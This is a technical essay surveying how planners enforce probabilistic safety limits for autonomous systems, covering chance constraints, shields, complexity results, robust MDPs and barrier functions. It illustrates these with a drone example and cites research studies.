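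Lee and colleagues tested the method on a grid with a cliff, where the agent moves in its chosen direction half the time and in a random direction otherwise. They tried limits from 0 to 1. For a wide range of limits around 0.8, the ordinary method was still switching between policies after 50 rounds, and it rated policies as safe that exceeded the limit. With recursive constraints and N = 15, the policies were stable after 15 rounds and stayed within the limit. The problem therefore also occurs outside the two-state example, but results from one small grid with limits near 80% give little indication of how often it would affect a real machine with a limit of 1%.

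*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023), a later journal article by the same researchers, defines an update that is provably stable but produces more conservative policies than recursive constraints. The article then relaxes this update with adaptive hysteresis. Hysteresis means that a switch depends on the previous setting as well as the present reading, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at one temperature and off at another. The relaxed version is less conservative than both other methods and stable on the counterexample, but it is a heuristic. It also comes closer to ensuring that a looser limit doesn't produce a more cautious policy, as one would expect of any such planner.

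### No reason to return after the first violation

If a limit from the start counts any exit from the safe set as a failure, a run fails at its first exit. Nothing the system does afterwards can therefore affect whether the limit holds.

For the drone, the chance of ever going off course is 20% under every policy, so a 20% limit on deviations rules out no policy. The fastest policy always continues without recovering, with a 10% chance of a crash after each deviation, and the limit gives no reason to choose a policy that recovers.

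Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, show this effect in general. They minimise expected cost over a fixed number of steps while keeping the system inside the safe set throughout with at least a given probability. The state includes a flag b, which starts at 1 and changes to 0 at the first exit:

b(next) = b if the next state is safe, and 0 otherwise

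The planner gives a reward of λ for finishing with b = 1 and adjusts λ until the probability of finishing that way is high enough. While b is 1, the policy balances cost against safety. Once b is 0, the reward is lost and the policy minimises cost alone. The best action in a given position can therefore depend on whether a violation has already occurred.

In one test, a simulated vehicle moved at constant speed under random disturbances for 20 steps, and its cost grew with the square of its distance from a target. It had to avoid a forbidden area with probability 0.9. Schmid and colleagues compared their optimal policy with an earlier method that adds a penalty for every step in the forbidden area. Both met the safety requirement. The earlier method made the vehicle leave the forbidden area as fast as possible, and its average cost was 7,580. The optimal policy's average cost was 4% lower,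 at 7,260, because it let a vehicle that had entered the area keep driving through it, which most operators would call a fault.

The second case is a fishery whose stock almost never recovers after falling below 13 units. The planner maximised the catch over 100 time steps while keeping the stock above that level with a probability of at least 75%. The optimal policy caught 130 units, compared with 122 under the per-step penalty, partly by catching all the remaining fish once the stock was severely depleted.

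### Ways to keep a reason to return

Penalizing each step outside the safe set gives the planner an incentive to move the vehicle out of the forbidden area, but it can distort the planner's other choices. In the fishery, the planner protected the stock until near the end, then chose to let it collapse when few steps remained to be penalized. Schmid and colleagues also describe a three-step case with two policies that do equally well on the task objective. One has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first step and staying unsafe, and the other has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last step. With a penalty of 1 per unsafe step, the expected penalties are 0.3 and 0.2, so the planner chooses the second policy even though it is twice as likely to become unsafe.

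The drone has a similar problem. On an average flight, it spends 0.2 minutes off course if it always presses on and 0.5 minutes if it always recovers, so a penalty per minute off course favours pressing on. The designer has to keep counting unsafe time after a crash. If a crashed drone counts as unsafe until an hour after take-off, the averages rise to about 1.4 minutes for pressing on and 0.6 minutes for recovering, so recovering is better.

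A return constraint avoids these distortions because it applies after the exit. Requiring the drone to be back on course at the next step with probability 0.95 lowers the risk off course to 1.7%. The designer can also apply the limit only to dead ends, so that a drone that has strayed breaks it only if it crashes. Careful flying after a gust then helps to meet the limit, but a 1% limit measured from take-off still permits the 5% risk.

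### An allowance that changes during the run

A planner can keep an allowance and revise it as events unfold, instead of setting one limit at the start or applying the same limit everywhere. The safety levels in the shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues work this way.

When a gust blows the drone off course, its allowance can rise from 1% to 5%. Bad luck therefore raises the allowance, while risk that the policy takes by choice lowers it. If a drone with an allowance q takes an action with an immediate crash probability d and survives in a single possible next state, its new allowance is

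q′ = (q − d) / (1 − d)

An allowance of 1% falls to about 0.6% after an action with a 0.4% risk. The docking drone could therefore make one quick attempt, but it would then have to be careful because less of the allowance would remain. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the policy depend on the allowance because they discount the reward but not the risk, and in that case an optimal policy that depends only on the original state may not exist.

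By itself, the carried allowance enforces only the limit from the start. But it makes the risk after each deviation visible, so a designer can set a ceiling on that risk. A 2% ceiling when the drone is off course gives the 1.70-minute policy in the table. No policy can meet a ceiling below 1.25%.

*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) applies a similar quantity, called "risk-to-go", to Haviv's example and obtains a time-consistent policy. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues deducts only a policy's extra risk, so a gust uses up none of the allowance. *ProSh* (2025) uses an estimate of the lowest achievable future cost and mixes the proposed action with the safest one when the allowance is too small for the proposed action alone. If the allowance is too small even for the safest action, *ProSh* uses only that action, much as in Lee and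 colleagues' rule. Errors in the estimate can push the total slightly over the limit.

Goodall and Belardinelli's step budgets come closer to setting a limit in every state. No budget exceeds the overall limit, so the task policy may never take more risk than that, even after a gust. Where the backup policy has to act, the remaining risk may still exceed the limit, as it does for the drone.

### Which applications suit which limit

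Schmid and colleagues say the policies their formulation produces are controversial for many uses. They consider the formulation suited to a system that returns to the same starting state after each run, repeats the run very many times and has nothing left to protect after a violation. A fleet of cheap drones over an empty field roughly fits if the limit covers only crashes. The owner cares about the number of drones lost per thousand flights, and a limit measured from take-off controls that number.

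A self-driving car has no such natural starting point. It may drive all day, so any moment chosen to start counting the risk would be arbitrary. The people at risk may also change after a deviation. If a gust carries the drone over a busy road, the drivers there face a 5% chance of a crash, and safe flights elsewhere don't reduce it. A limit that applies in every state protects them better, with the least unsafe action allowed when no action meets the limit. Such a limit also suits a system that may be switched on in an unusual state.

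If a regulator has fixed the total risk for a run but the controller replans during it, the planner should carry the remaining risk allowance into each new plan. Restoring the full limit each time lets the total risk exceed that limit, as it did for the docking drone, which reached 1.6%. Keeping the original plan means ignoring whatever the controller has learned since.

When both kinds of limit are feasible, designers could test them on the same model, with the same limit at the start, and compare the cost, the total accident rate and the highest risk after each kind of deviation. Lee and colleagues' grid experiment compared two ways of applying a limit in every state, and Schmid and colleagues compared two ways of penalizing violations, so neither measured this trade-off. For the inspection drone, always recovering reduces the risk off course from 5% to 1.25% and adds 14 seconds to the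 average flight. Over 10,000 flights, that means 75 fewer crashes and 39 more hours of flying. An owner might accept this trade-off for a drone over the road but not for one over an empty field.

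## How much computing does an exact guarantee need?

The linear program for the inspection drone has three unknowns. It would have millions if it also tracked the drone's position and battery, and path constraints, deadlines and risk allowances would each multiply that number.

### How a model grows

Suppose the drone flies over a grid of 100 by 100 positions, its battery has 101 levels from 0% to 100%, and it can choose among five actions. The linear program has one unknown for each action in each state:

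| What the state contains | States | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| … and battery level | 1.01 million | 5.05 million |
| … and a four-state automaton for a path constraint | 4.04 million | 20.2 million |
| … and 100 levels of risk allowance | 404 million | 2.02 billion |

Storing one eight-byte number for each of the 2.02 billion unknowns takes 16 gigabytes, not including the equations. The count of unknowns covers only the five physical actions. In the shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the policy also chooses an allowance for every possible next state, so an action with two possible outcomes would have up to 10,000 versions. An owner who only wants a limit from take-off can leave out the allowance, because one extra row in the program enforces that limit.

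Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the running time grows with the size of the input. An algorithm takes polynomial time if doubling the input multiplies the time by at most a fixed factor, such as 8. In exponential time, adding a single item to the input can double the time. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a warehouse produce over a million states, so an algorithm can take polynomial time when the input is measured by the number of states and exponential time when it is measured by the length of the description.

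### From mixing policies to picking one

Linear programming finds the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions when policies can be randomised and the constraints limit expected totals. The problem is comparatively easy because the planner can mix any two policies in any proportion, so a solver can always move gradually from a worse solution towards a better one.

Polynomial time can still be long. In Teichteil-Königsbuch's experiments with path constraints, slightly more than twice as many cells took 38 times as long.

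If the owner rules out random choices, the planner can no longer mix policies to get trade-offs that fall between them. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* shows that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a round trip can visit every point on a map exactly once.

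A small example explains the connection. A robot starts at one of four stations, and the planner counts its visits to that station, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. If a deterministic policy brings the robot back every k steps, the count is

1 + 0.9ᵏ + 0.9²ᵏ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

The count is 5.26 for a loop of two steps, 3.69 for three and 2.91 for all four stations. If the robot never returns, it is 1. If the constraints require a count between 2 and 3, the only deterministic policies that meet them are complete round trips, so finding one means solving the Hamiltonian cycle problem. A randomised policy can meet the same constraints without a round trip, for example by choosing between a two-step loop and a route that never returns.

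The best randomised policy is nevertheless almost deterministic. Like the inspection drone, the drone on the grid needs to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state per limit, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that this holds even with infinitely many states. The designer can replace the random choice with whichever of the two actions keeps the risk within the limit. This keeps the safety guarantee, but the result may not be the best deterministic policy.

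Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, find the best deterministic policy with mixed integer programming, which restricts some unknowns to whole numbers. Such a program can have a yes-or-no unknown for every action in every state and permit at most one "yes" per state. The grid would need 5.05 million of these unknowns. Solvers can discard many combinations at once, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially.

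The difficulty can disappear in continuous models. If no single state has a positive probability of occurring, a deterministic policy can match any randomised one, because it can use tiny differences in the drone's position to choose between actions instead of choosing at random.

### Keeping a total within a budget

A limit on average battery use is easy to handle, but a limit on the probability of running out is harder. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) give the example of a traveller who wants a probability above 0.9 of getting from Copenhagen to Kyoto within 15 hours, although congestion in Singapore may cause a delay. The route with the shortest average time may be the wrong choice, just as someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average.

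The best decision depends on how much time the traveller has already used, so the planner has to include that time in the state. A budget of 15 hours has 900 levels if time is counted in minutes and 54,000 if it is counted in seconds. Switching from minutes to seconds adds only two digits to the input but multiplies the number of states by 60.

The problem is hard even if the policy is fixed. Suppose a drone's route has 30 legs, and each leg has an even chance of a headwind that uses a certain extra amount of energy. There are about a billion combinations of headwinds, and the probability of staying within the energy budget is the share of them whose total fits. If the amounts are small whole numbers, many combinations have the same total and the planner can count them together. If the amounts are long, precise numbers, almost every combination may have its own total.

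Haase and Kiefer classify the problem as follows, for conditions that may combine several budget limits:

| Type of system | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy, no loops | PP-complete |
| Fixed policy, loops | solvable in PSPACE |
| Choice of actions, no loops | PSPACE-complete |
| Choice of actions, loops | EXP-complete |

PP contains all of NP and includes problems such as deciding whether at least half of all possibilities satisfy a condition. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains the problems it can solve in exponential time. "Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class. An EXP-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe the same is true of complete problems in the other classes, but nobody has proved it.

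In practice, designers round quantities such as battery use. If the planner rounds each step's battery use up to a whole per cent, it never underestimates the risk of running out. But a flight of 100 steps that each use 0.4% then appears to need the whole battery instead of 40% of it, so the planner may reject safe flights.

In *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham look for the policy most likely to stay within a budget. Because the remaining budget never rises, their algorithms can group states that lead to each other into components and solve each component once, in an order that avoids going back. Random models with 10,000 states grew to about 30 million components when the budget equalled the lowest possible average cost. The fastest algorithm solved them in 10 seconds, while ordinary value iteration took 478 seconds, not counting the time to build the larger model.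 On one benchmark, however, the same algorithm took twice as long as value iteration.

Even the best policy stayed within that budget only 64% of the time. Raising the budget by 50% increased this to 79%. The inspection drone shows a similar gap between the average and a reliable budget. If it always recovers, its average flight takes 1.75 minutes, but it needs a 7-minute battery to cover 99% of flights.

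Haase and Kiefer find such a budget by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For the recovering drone, their formula gives about 28 million minutes as a budget that is certain to be large enough. Starting from that range, 25 halvings are enough to find the answer, 7 minutes.

### Limits that several machines share

Ten drones on the grid have about 10⁶⁰ joint states. If the drones don't affect each other, the planner can handle each one separately, but a shared limit on power or charging stations makes each drone's plan depend on the others'.

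De Nijs and Stuckey (2020), in *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard if a shared limit must hold at every step without exception. Their proof translates logical formulas into planning problems. One example is

for some x₁, for every x₂, for some x₃: (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃)

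Deciding whether formulas of this kind are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The translation works like this:

1. Each variable becomes an agent that starts undecided and later becomes true or false.
2. The agents take turns. An agent for a "for some" variable chooses its value, while a "for every" variable gets a random value, with equal probabilities.
3. The planner then checks one bracket per step. Each agent selects "true" or "false" again and loses a point if this differs from its own value. It also uses one unit of a shared resource unless its selection makes the bracket true.
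4. With three agents, the limit is two units per step, so at least one agent has to make the bracket true.

The agents can avoid losing any points exactly when the formula is true. Each random value has a positive probability, so a policy that avoids all losses must work for every value, as "for every" in the formula requires. In the example, the first agent chooses "true" and the third chooses the opposite of the value the second received. The third agent must therefore know the second agent's state, even though the two move independently.

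Rounding does not help here, because every agent already uses either zero or one unit. In this respect, shared limits are harder than budgets, which become manageable when costs are small whole numbers.

If the limit only has to hold on average, the problem becomes a linear program whose size grows in proportion to the number of drones. But a plan that meets the limit on average can still exceed it often. If ten drones share five chargers and each independently needs a charger half the time, average demand is five, but demand exceeds five 38% of the time.

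### When the machine cannot see its state

A drone with an unreliable position sensor has to plan with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the drone might be in. On the grid, one belief has 1.01 million probabilities, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. The planner can use the history of actions and sensor readings instead, but with five actions and three possible readings, there are 577 billion ten-step histories.

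Planning with hidden states over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard even without a safety limit. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a goal with a given probability. Exact planning is therefore realistic only for small or specially structured problems, and most planners for constrained POMDPs search a limited number of steps ahead.

### Exact answers from part of the model

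These results describe the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Some researchers therefore still look for exact solutions but try to examine only part of the model. If an exact policy is computed in advance, engineers can inspect it before the first flight, and the machine only has to look up its actions.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, want to know whether any policy can avoid all failure states with certainty. Their models list the possible outcomes of each action but not the probabilities. They compare three algorithms:

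| Algorithm | Method | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | works backwards from the failure states | proportional to the number of possible transitions |
| TarjanSafe | follows one path at a time, as deep as possible | exponential in the number of states and actions |
| iPI | tries to prove a policy safe and changes it where the proof fails | at most transitions × states |

Prop-U has the best worst-case time but ran out of memory because there were too many failure states to list. TarjanSafe may examine the same states repeatedly. In a model with 30 layers of two states each, where a path can pass through either state in every layer, it has to follow over a billion paths.

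iPI combines the strengths of the other two. It starts with a policy and follows everything that could happen under it. When every action in a state might lead to trouble, it marks that state as unsafe and adjusts the policy. Each round either marks at least one more state or ends the search, which limits the number of rounds. On the drone's grid, with three outcomes per action, the worst case would be about 15 trillion steps. But if the drone has a safe loop of 200 states and iPI tries it first, it has to examine only those 200.

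In the tests, iPI decided almost all cases within a second, including problems with up to 80 whole-number variables. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on most cases and exponentially faster on a version of *Flappy Bird* in which a bird must fly around a track forever without hitting an obstacle.

The answer is exact, but it covers only the states the safe policy can reach. If a disturbance that the model omits pushes the machine into any other state, the planner has to run the test again. Like a classical shield, the method also ignores how likely each outcome is, so it would class the inspection drone as unsafe from take-off.

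Where probabilities matter, the planner can build the linear program gradually. The i-dual algorithm, published by Felipe Trevizan and colleagues in 2016, begins with the states near the start and uses optimistic estimates of the remaining reward and cost at the edge of this region. It solves the small program, adds the states the solution would reach, and repeats. Because the estimates are never too pessimistic, the final policy is optimal. If good policies reach only 5% of the drone's states, the program may need about 250,000 unknowns instead of 5.05 million.

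De Nijs and Stuckey found that i-dual was no faster than solving the full program in their tests with several agents, and it timed out on some of the larger problems. They suggest that the gradual approach didn't help because their agents reached too much of the model.

Column generation, which splits the problem into one part per agent, worked better. It sets a penalty for each unit of the shared resource, and each agent plans alone with that penalty. A small linear program then mixes the agents' policies to meet the limit on average and calculates a new penalty. When the penalty stops changing, the mixture is optimal. In some tests, column generation was up to ten times faster than the full program or i-dual. It can also handle agents with hidden states if each agent's planning problem is small enough.

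### Grids and barrier functions for continuous systems

Real positions and speeds are continuous, so even a small system has infinitely many states. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) compares the two main ways of handling this. Both calculate a lower bound on the probability that a system stays in its safe set for H steps, and both are sound, meaning the bound never exceeds the true probability.

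A finite abstraction divides the safe set into cells. The planner calculates the lowest and highest probability of moving from each cell to each other cell. It then works backwards from the last step, assuming the worst case within these ranges, to get a bound on the probability of staying safe. As the cells get smaller, this bound approaches the true probability.

A barrier function B assigns a number to every state. It is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Let η be its highest value among the starting states and β the largest amount by which its expected value can rise in one step. Then

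probability of staying safe for H steps ≥ 1 − (η + β × H)

In one example, the state is a single number x that changes at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. It starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The function B(x) = x² satisfies the conditions. Its highest starting value is 0.0625 and its expected value rises by 0.01 per step, so the bound is 1 − (0.0625 + 0.1), or about 0.84. Laurenti and Lahijanian report these bounds:

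| Method | Lower bound on safety |
|---|---|
| Barrier function, a fourth-degree polynomial | 0.8275 |
| 20 cells | 0.756 |
| 100 cells | 0.975 |

The true probability is about 0.99. If a regulator required 0.95, only the fine grid could show that the system complies. The barrier function's bound also falls steadily with time. For B(x) = x², it reaches zero after 94 steps, when the real system still has roughly a 40% chance of being safe.

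The fine grid needs far more computing in higher dimensions. A drone with three coordinates for position and three for velocity would need 100⁶ cells, or a trillion, and the planner has to solve a small linear program for each cell at every step. A barrier function is less accurate but needs less computing, because it requires solving only one optimisation problem, though that problem can be difficult. Higher dimensions make barrier functions harder to compute too, since polynomials need many more terms and a neural network used as a barrier function becomes much harder to verify.

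Both methods measure the time until the first exit from the safe set. If the noise can be arbitrarily large, the state eventually leaves any bounded safe set, so a long-running system also needs a plan for recovery.

### Planning with approximations

Other researchers accept an approximate policy and do the planning while the machine is running. They can then focus on the current situation, whereas a policy computed in advance may cover millions of states that never occur.

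De Nijs and Stuckey combine the two approaches for agents that share a resource. They first use column generation, which meets the limit only on average. During the run, the planner replans if the next actions would exceed the limit, or if simulated future use of the resource differs too much from the original prediction. It then draws random combinations of policies until it finds one that meets the limit at the current step. If 60% of combinations break the limit, ten draws all fail only about 0.6% of the time. If they do all fail, the planner can choose the policy that uses the least of the resource for each agent.

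They tested this on heating systems that shared a varying supply of solar power, and on Mars rovers that could use a shared resource to lower the risk of a breakdown from 20% to 5% per move:

| Method | Does the shared limit hold? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for all agents together | always | too slow for more than a few agents or steps |
| Reserve resources in advance | always | cautious, and also slow |
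| Meet the limit on average | no, it regularly fails | unsuitable for firm limits |
| Plan for lower average use | violations capped at about 5% | lower reward, slow simulations |
| Replan when necessary | always | agents must communicate, no proof of the best reward |

On small heating problems, replanning earned almost as much reward as the optimal policy and took much less time. Replanning at every step was slower. It also earned less on the heating systems, because each new draw was biased toward cautious combinations.

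To keep the probability of excess demand below 5%, the ten drones with five chargers have to lower their average demand from five chargers to about three. Replanning avoids this loss, but its guarantee assumes that every agent can always choose an action that uses no resources. A heater can meet this assumption by switching off, but a drone cannot while it is flying.

Tree search also plans during the run, by exploring possible futures from the current state. With five actions and two outcomes each, there are only 100,000 five-step paths. De Nijs and Stuckey doubt that tree search would work for many agents. Ten drones with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, so a search could not try each one often enough to estimate its results.

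Rare accidents cause a similar problem for a single drone. To be 95% confident that an action's crash probability is below 1%, the planner needs about 300 simulated runs without a crash. For a limit of one in a million, it needs about three million. With fewer runs, the planner is less certain that the action meets the limit, and it may not find the best plan. If it looks only a few steps ahead, it also has to estimate the risk after those steps. If that estimate is too low, the drone may exceed the limit. Using a proven upper bound prevents this but makes the drone more cautious.

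### Exact checks of approximate policies

A designer who gives up the best possible reward can still keep the risk limit. The designer finds a policy by an approximate method and then calculates its risk exactly from the linear equations for a fixed policy. The problem of the drone on the grid has 1.01 million of these equations, but each contains only a few unknowns, and such checks took little of the time in Teichteil-Königsbuch's experiments.

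If the policy fails the check, the designer must still find which decision to change. Schmalz and Jain developed iPI for this purpose. Given a run in which a learned policy fails, their test finds the action that led from a state where safety was still possible to one where it was not.

Haase and Kiefer's results show that calculating the probability of exceeding a budget is hard even for a fixed policy when costs are numbers with many digits. A planner that searches again at every step also has no finished policy to check. The designer would have to calculate in advance what it will do in every state, which is the work that planning during the run was supposed to avoid.

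## Does the guarantee survive an inaccurate model?

A planner proves that a safety limit holds in a model. If it calculates a 1% crash risk for a drone, the real drone will crash on 1% of flights only if the model is right. Critics conclude that an exact calculation with estimated inputs implies more certainty than anyone has. Defenders reply that a designer can also plan for uncertainty about the model, by replacing each doubtful probability with a range and requiring the limit to hold throughout the range.

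### How much error the drone can tolerate

Let q be the probability that the recovery manoeuvre ends in a crash. If the drone always recovers, its crash probability for the whole flight is

0.2q / (0.8 + 0.2q)

At q = 0.05, this gives 1.23%, which exceeds the owner's 1% limit. The policy meets the limit as long as q is no higher than about 0.04, four times the assumed 0.01.

The fastest policy under the limit already uses the whole 1% allowance, so it exceeds the limit if q is underestimated at all. With q = 0.05, it crashes on 1.56% of flights.

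Planning can also favour actions that look safer in the data than they are. Suppose five recovery manoeuvres each end in a crash 3% of the time, and engineers have tried each one 20 times. The chance that at least one of them never crashed in its trials is 98%. A planner that estimates risk directly from these trials will choose such a manoeuvre and treat it as free of risk.

A range can cover a probability that is wrong or changes with the season, but not an outcome that the model leaves out, such as a compass failure during the return.

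### How many recoveries a designer has to observe

If the true crash rate is q, the probability that n recoveries all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. A designer who has seen n recoveries without a crash can exclude q at 95% confidence if this probability is at most 0.05. Since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048 and 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495, it takes 59 recoveries without a crash to exclude a rate of 5%, and 299 to exclude a rate of 1%. If one of the recoveries ends in a crash, the designer needs 93 and 473 recoveries in total, respectively.

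The inspection drone strays so often that 299 recoveries would take only about 1,200 flights. A drone that strayed once in 1,000 flights would need about 299,000. Flights without deviations provide no data about recovery, so the better a task policy avoids deviations, the longer it takes to test the recovery policy.

Engineers can speed up the test by pushing the drone off course on purpose, but a push in calm air may be easier to recover from than a real gust. A good drone may also fail the test. If its true crash rate is exactly 1%, it has only a 5% chance of completing 299 recoveries without a crash.

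Prior knowledge can partly replace observations. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, estimate the rates of events that have never happened, such as catastrophic damage. They ask experts only for rough statements, because a complete probability distribution for such an event is hard to justify. They then use the observed time without damage to calculate the lowest and highest estimates that any prior belief consistent with those statements could give.

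For example, suppose an engineer is 90% sure that damage occurs less than once per 1,000 hours on average, but doesn't know how high the rate could be otherwise. Before the robot has run, the expected rate has no upper bound. After 1,000 hours without damage, the formula bounds the expected rate at 1.04 events per 1,000 hours. The true rate may still be higher, and the bound depends on whether the engineer's 90% was justified.

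### Planning for the worst plausible model

A robust MDP contains a set of possible transition probabilities in place of a single value for each transition. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this uncertainty set as all the plausible probabilities, for example those consistent with past data. The planner looks for the policy with the best result in the worst case. For the risk of a crash, the recursion becomes

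r(s) = minₐ max over p in P(s, a) of Σⱼ p(j) × r(j)

Here P(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities for action a in state s. The planner chooses the action, and an imagined opponent then chooses the most harmful probabilities in the set. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains that applying such equations repeatedly gives the worst-case value, just as ordinary value iteration gives the value for a known model.

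If each probability has its own interval, the planner can find the worst case quickly. It sets every probability to its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the riskiest next states first, up to their upper limits.

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value. For crash risk, the worst case is an upper bound. Either bound holds only if the set of models contains the true one. If the designer derived a range at 95% confidence, the range could still miss the true value and the limit could fail.

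The table applies this to the drone, assuming that only the crash rate of the recovery manoeuvre is uncertain and that every observed recovery succeeded. The last two columns show how the robust policy performs if the true crash rate is 1%.

| Recoveries without a crash | Highest crash rate not excluded | Share of deviations followed by recovery | Actual crash probability | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
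| 59 | 5.0% | no policy meets the limit | – | – |
| 73 | 4.0% | 99.6% | 0.26% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 82% | 0.62% | 1.63 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 62% | 1.0% | 1.51 |

With data from 59 recoveries, the drone has to stay on the ground. With data from 73, it can fly but has to recover almost every time. More data let it continue more often without recovering. This saves up to 14 seconds per flight, so caution slows this drone only slightly once it has enough data to fly.

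### A worst-case limit on reaching error states

Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu (2016), in *Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints*, combine a robust MDP with a safety limit. They want the highest worst-case reward among policies for which

highest probability, over all models in the set, of ever reaching an error state ≤ η

An exact solution may need memory and random choices. They therefore replace the limit with a stricter one that is easier to enforce:

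1. Give each action a cost equal to its worst-case probability of leading directly to an error state.
2. Require the total cost along every possible path to stay within η.
3. Add the remaining budget to the state and subtract each cost from it.
4. Delete every action that could exceed the budget or lead to a state with no permitted action, and repeat until nothing more has to go.
5. Find the policy with the best worst-case reward among the remaining actions.

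Dimitrova and colleagues prove that a policy's worst-case risk never exceeds its largest total cost on any path, so every policy that passes the test meets the original limit. The test is too strict because it adds up the risks along a path without accounting for the chance that the system never reaches the later ones.

In one example, a fast route has two steps, each with a worst-case risk of 0.3. The risks add up to 0.6, but the probability of an error is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Under a limit of 0.55, the method rejects this route and chooses a slower one with three steps, each with a risk of 0.15. In another example, with a limit of 0.05, choosing between two policies by coin toss would double the expected reward from 0.30 to 0.60 and still meet the limit, but the method cannot use this mixture.

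Loops cause a more serious problem. The inspection drone can stray and recover any number of times, and each recovery adds at least 1 percentage point to the path's total risk, so whatever the limit, some possible path exceeds it. The method therefore rejects the policy of always recovering, although that policy's risk in the original model is only 0.25%. It accepts the policy of always pressing on if the limit is 10%, because that policy takes the 10% risk at most once. If the drone could land safely after returning to its course, the method would allow one recovery under a 1% limit.

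Dimitrova and colleagues show the method only on small worked examples and report no computing times. They also assume all the models in the set have the same possible transitions, so the method does not protect against an outcome the designer forgot.

### What robustness costs

The loss in performance depends on how wide the ranges are. *Fuz-RL* (2026) defines the general problem as finding a policy that stays within a safety budget in every model within a given radius of the estimated one. If each of the drone's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.02, always recovering has a worst-case risk of 0.84%, which is within the limit. At 0.03, its worst-case risk is 1.18%, and no policy meets the limit.

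Most planners keep computation manageable by treating the uncertainty about each action in each state as independent. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) calls this property rectangularity and uses independent uncertainty sets for each action in each state. Assuming independence can make the planner too cautious. Suppose nobody knows whether a drone's load sits too far forward or too far back. In one case, climbing has a 2% risk of a crash and descending has none, and in the other the risks are reversed. A flight with one climb and one descent has a 2% risk either way, but a planner that treats the two risks as independent assumes nearly 4%.

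Modelling the connection would remove this excess, but *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that finding the best robust policy is then NP-hard in general, even for convex sets. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) allows general sets, but it assumes that the worst-case value of a policy is already available, so the hard calculation still has to be done separately.

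Learned risk estimates involve a similar trade-off. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues write that existing safe exploration methods often produce overly conservative policies. They report about 40% fewer violations when caution depends on how uncertain the risk estimate is.

### When the safety requirement is incomplete

Even with the right probabilities, the machine can do harm if nobody has specified what it must avoid. For example, the drone's recovery manoeuvre may take it low over a neighbour's garden. Limiting crashes does not prevent this, and neither does using wider ranges of probabilities.

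Zhang and colleagues divide the features of a robot's surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. The robot has to leave the uncertain features alone until it has permission to change them. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch, but every route involves dirtying a carpet, moving a box or opening a door.

A linear program searches for a policy that reaches the goal often enough and spends no time in states where a protected or uncertain feature differs from its initial value. The robot therefore cannot change such a feature even temporarily. For example, it cannot open a protected door and close it again, although Weld and Etzioni's restore rule would allow that.

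If no such policy exists, the robot asks about one feature at a time, and the order affects how many questions it needs. Suppose both routes cross carpet A, and one then crosses carpet B and the other carpet C. The probability that the user allows a carpet to get dirty is 0.5 for A and 0.6 each for B and C. Asking about A first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. If the robot instead starts with the carpet that the user is most likely to allow on the most promising route, it needs 2.24 questions on average.

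Finding the best order of questions exactly takes too long when there are many features, so Zhang and colleagues estimate how much each question would help. In simulated grids of 36 cells with 10 to 14 carpets, their two methods needed almost as few questions as the best order. With 14 carpets, finding the best order took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either method.

The approach assumes that someone has already listed every relevant feature and that the user understands the questions. The questions can reveal a missing rule only if the feature it concerns is on the list, so the drone will not ask about the garden if nobody listed it.

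### Applications in simulation and in the field

In *Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations*, Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) plan manoeuvres for GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that measure Earth's gravity. Air resistance slowly lowers their orbit, at a rate that depends on solar activity. The satellites should stay above 300 km with a required probability and raise their orbit no more than once every three months. The model has 1,500 altitude bands and 500 fuel levels, and the planner decides each month whether to order a manoeuvre.

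The planner first maximises observation quality without the safety limit, then checks the resulting policy. Rommel and colleagues report an almost zero probability of falling below 300 km, a 95% chance of a final altitude above 425 km, and an average final altitude of 410 km. If all these figures describe the same flights, the remaining 5% would have to end at 125 km or lower on average, which contradicts the first figure.

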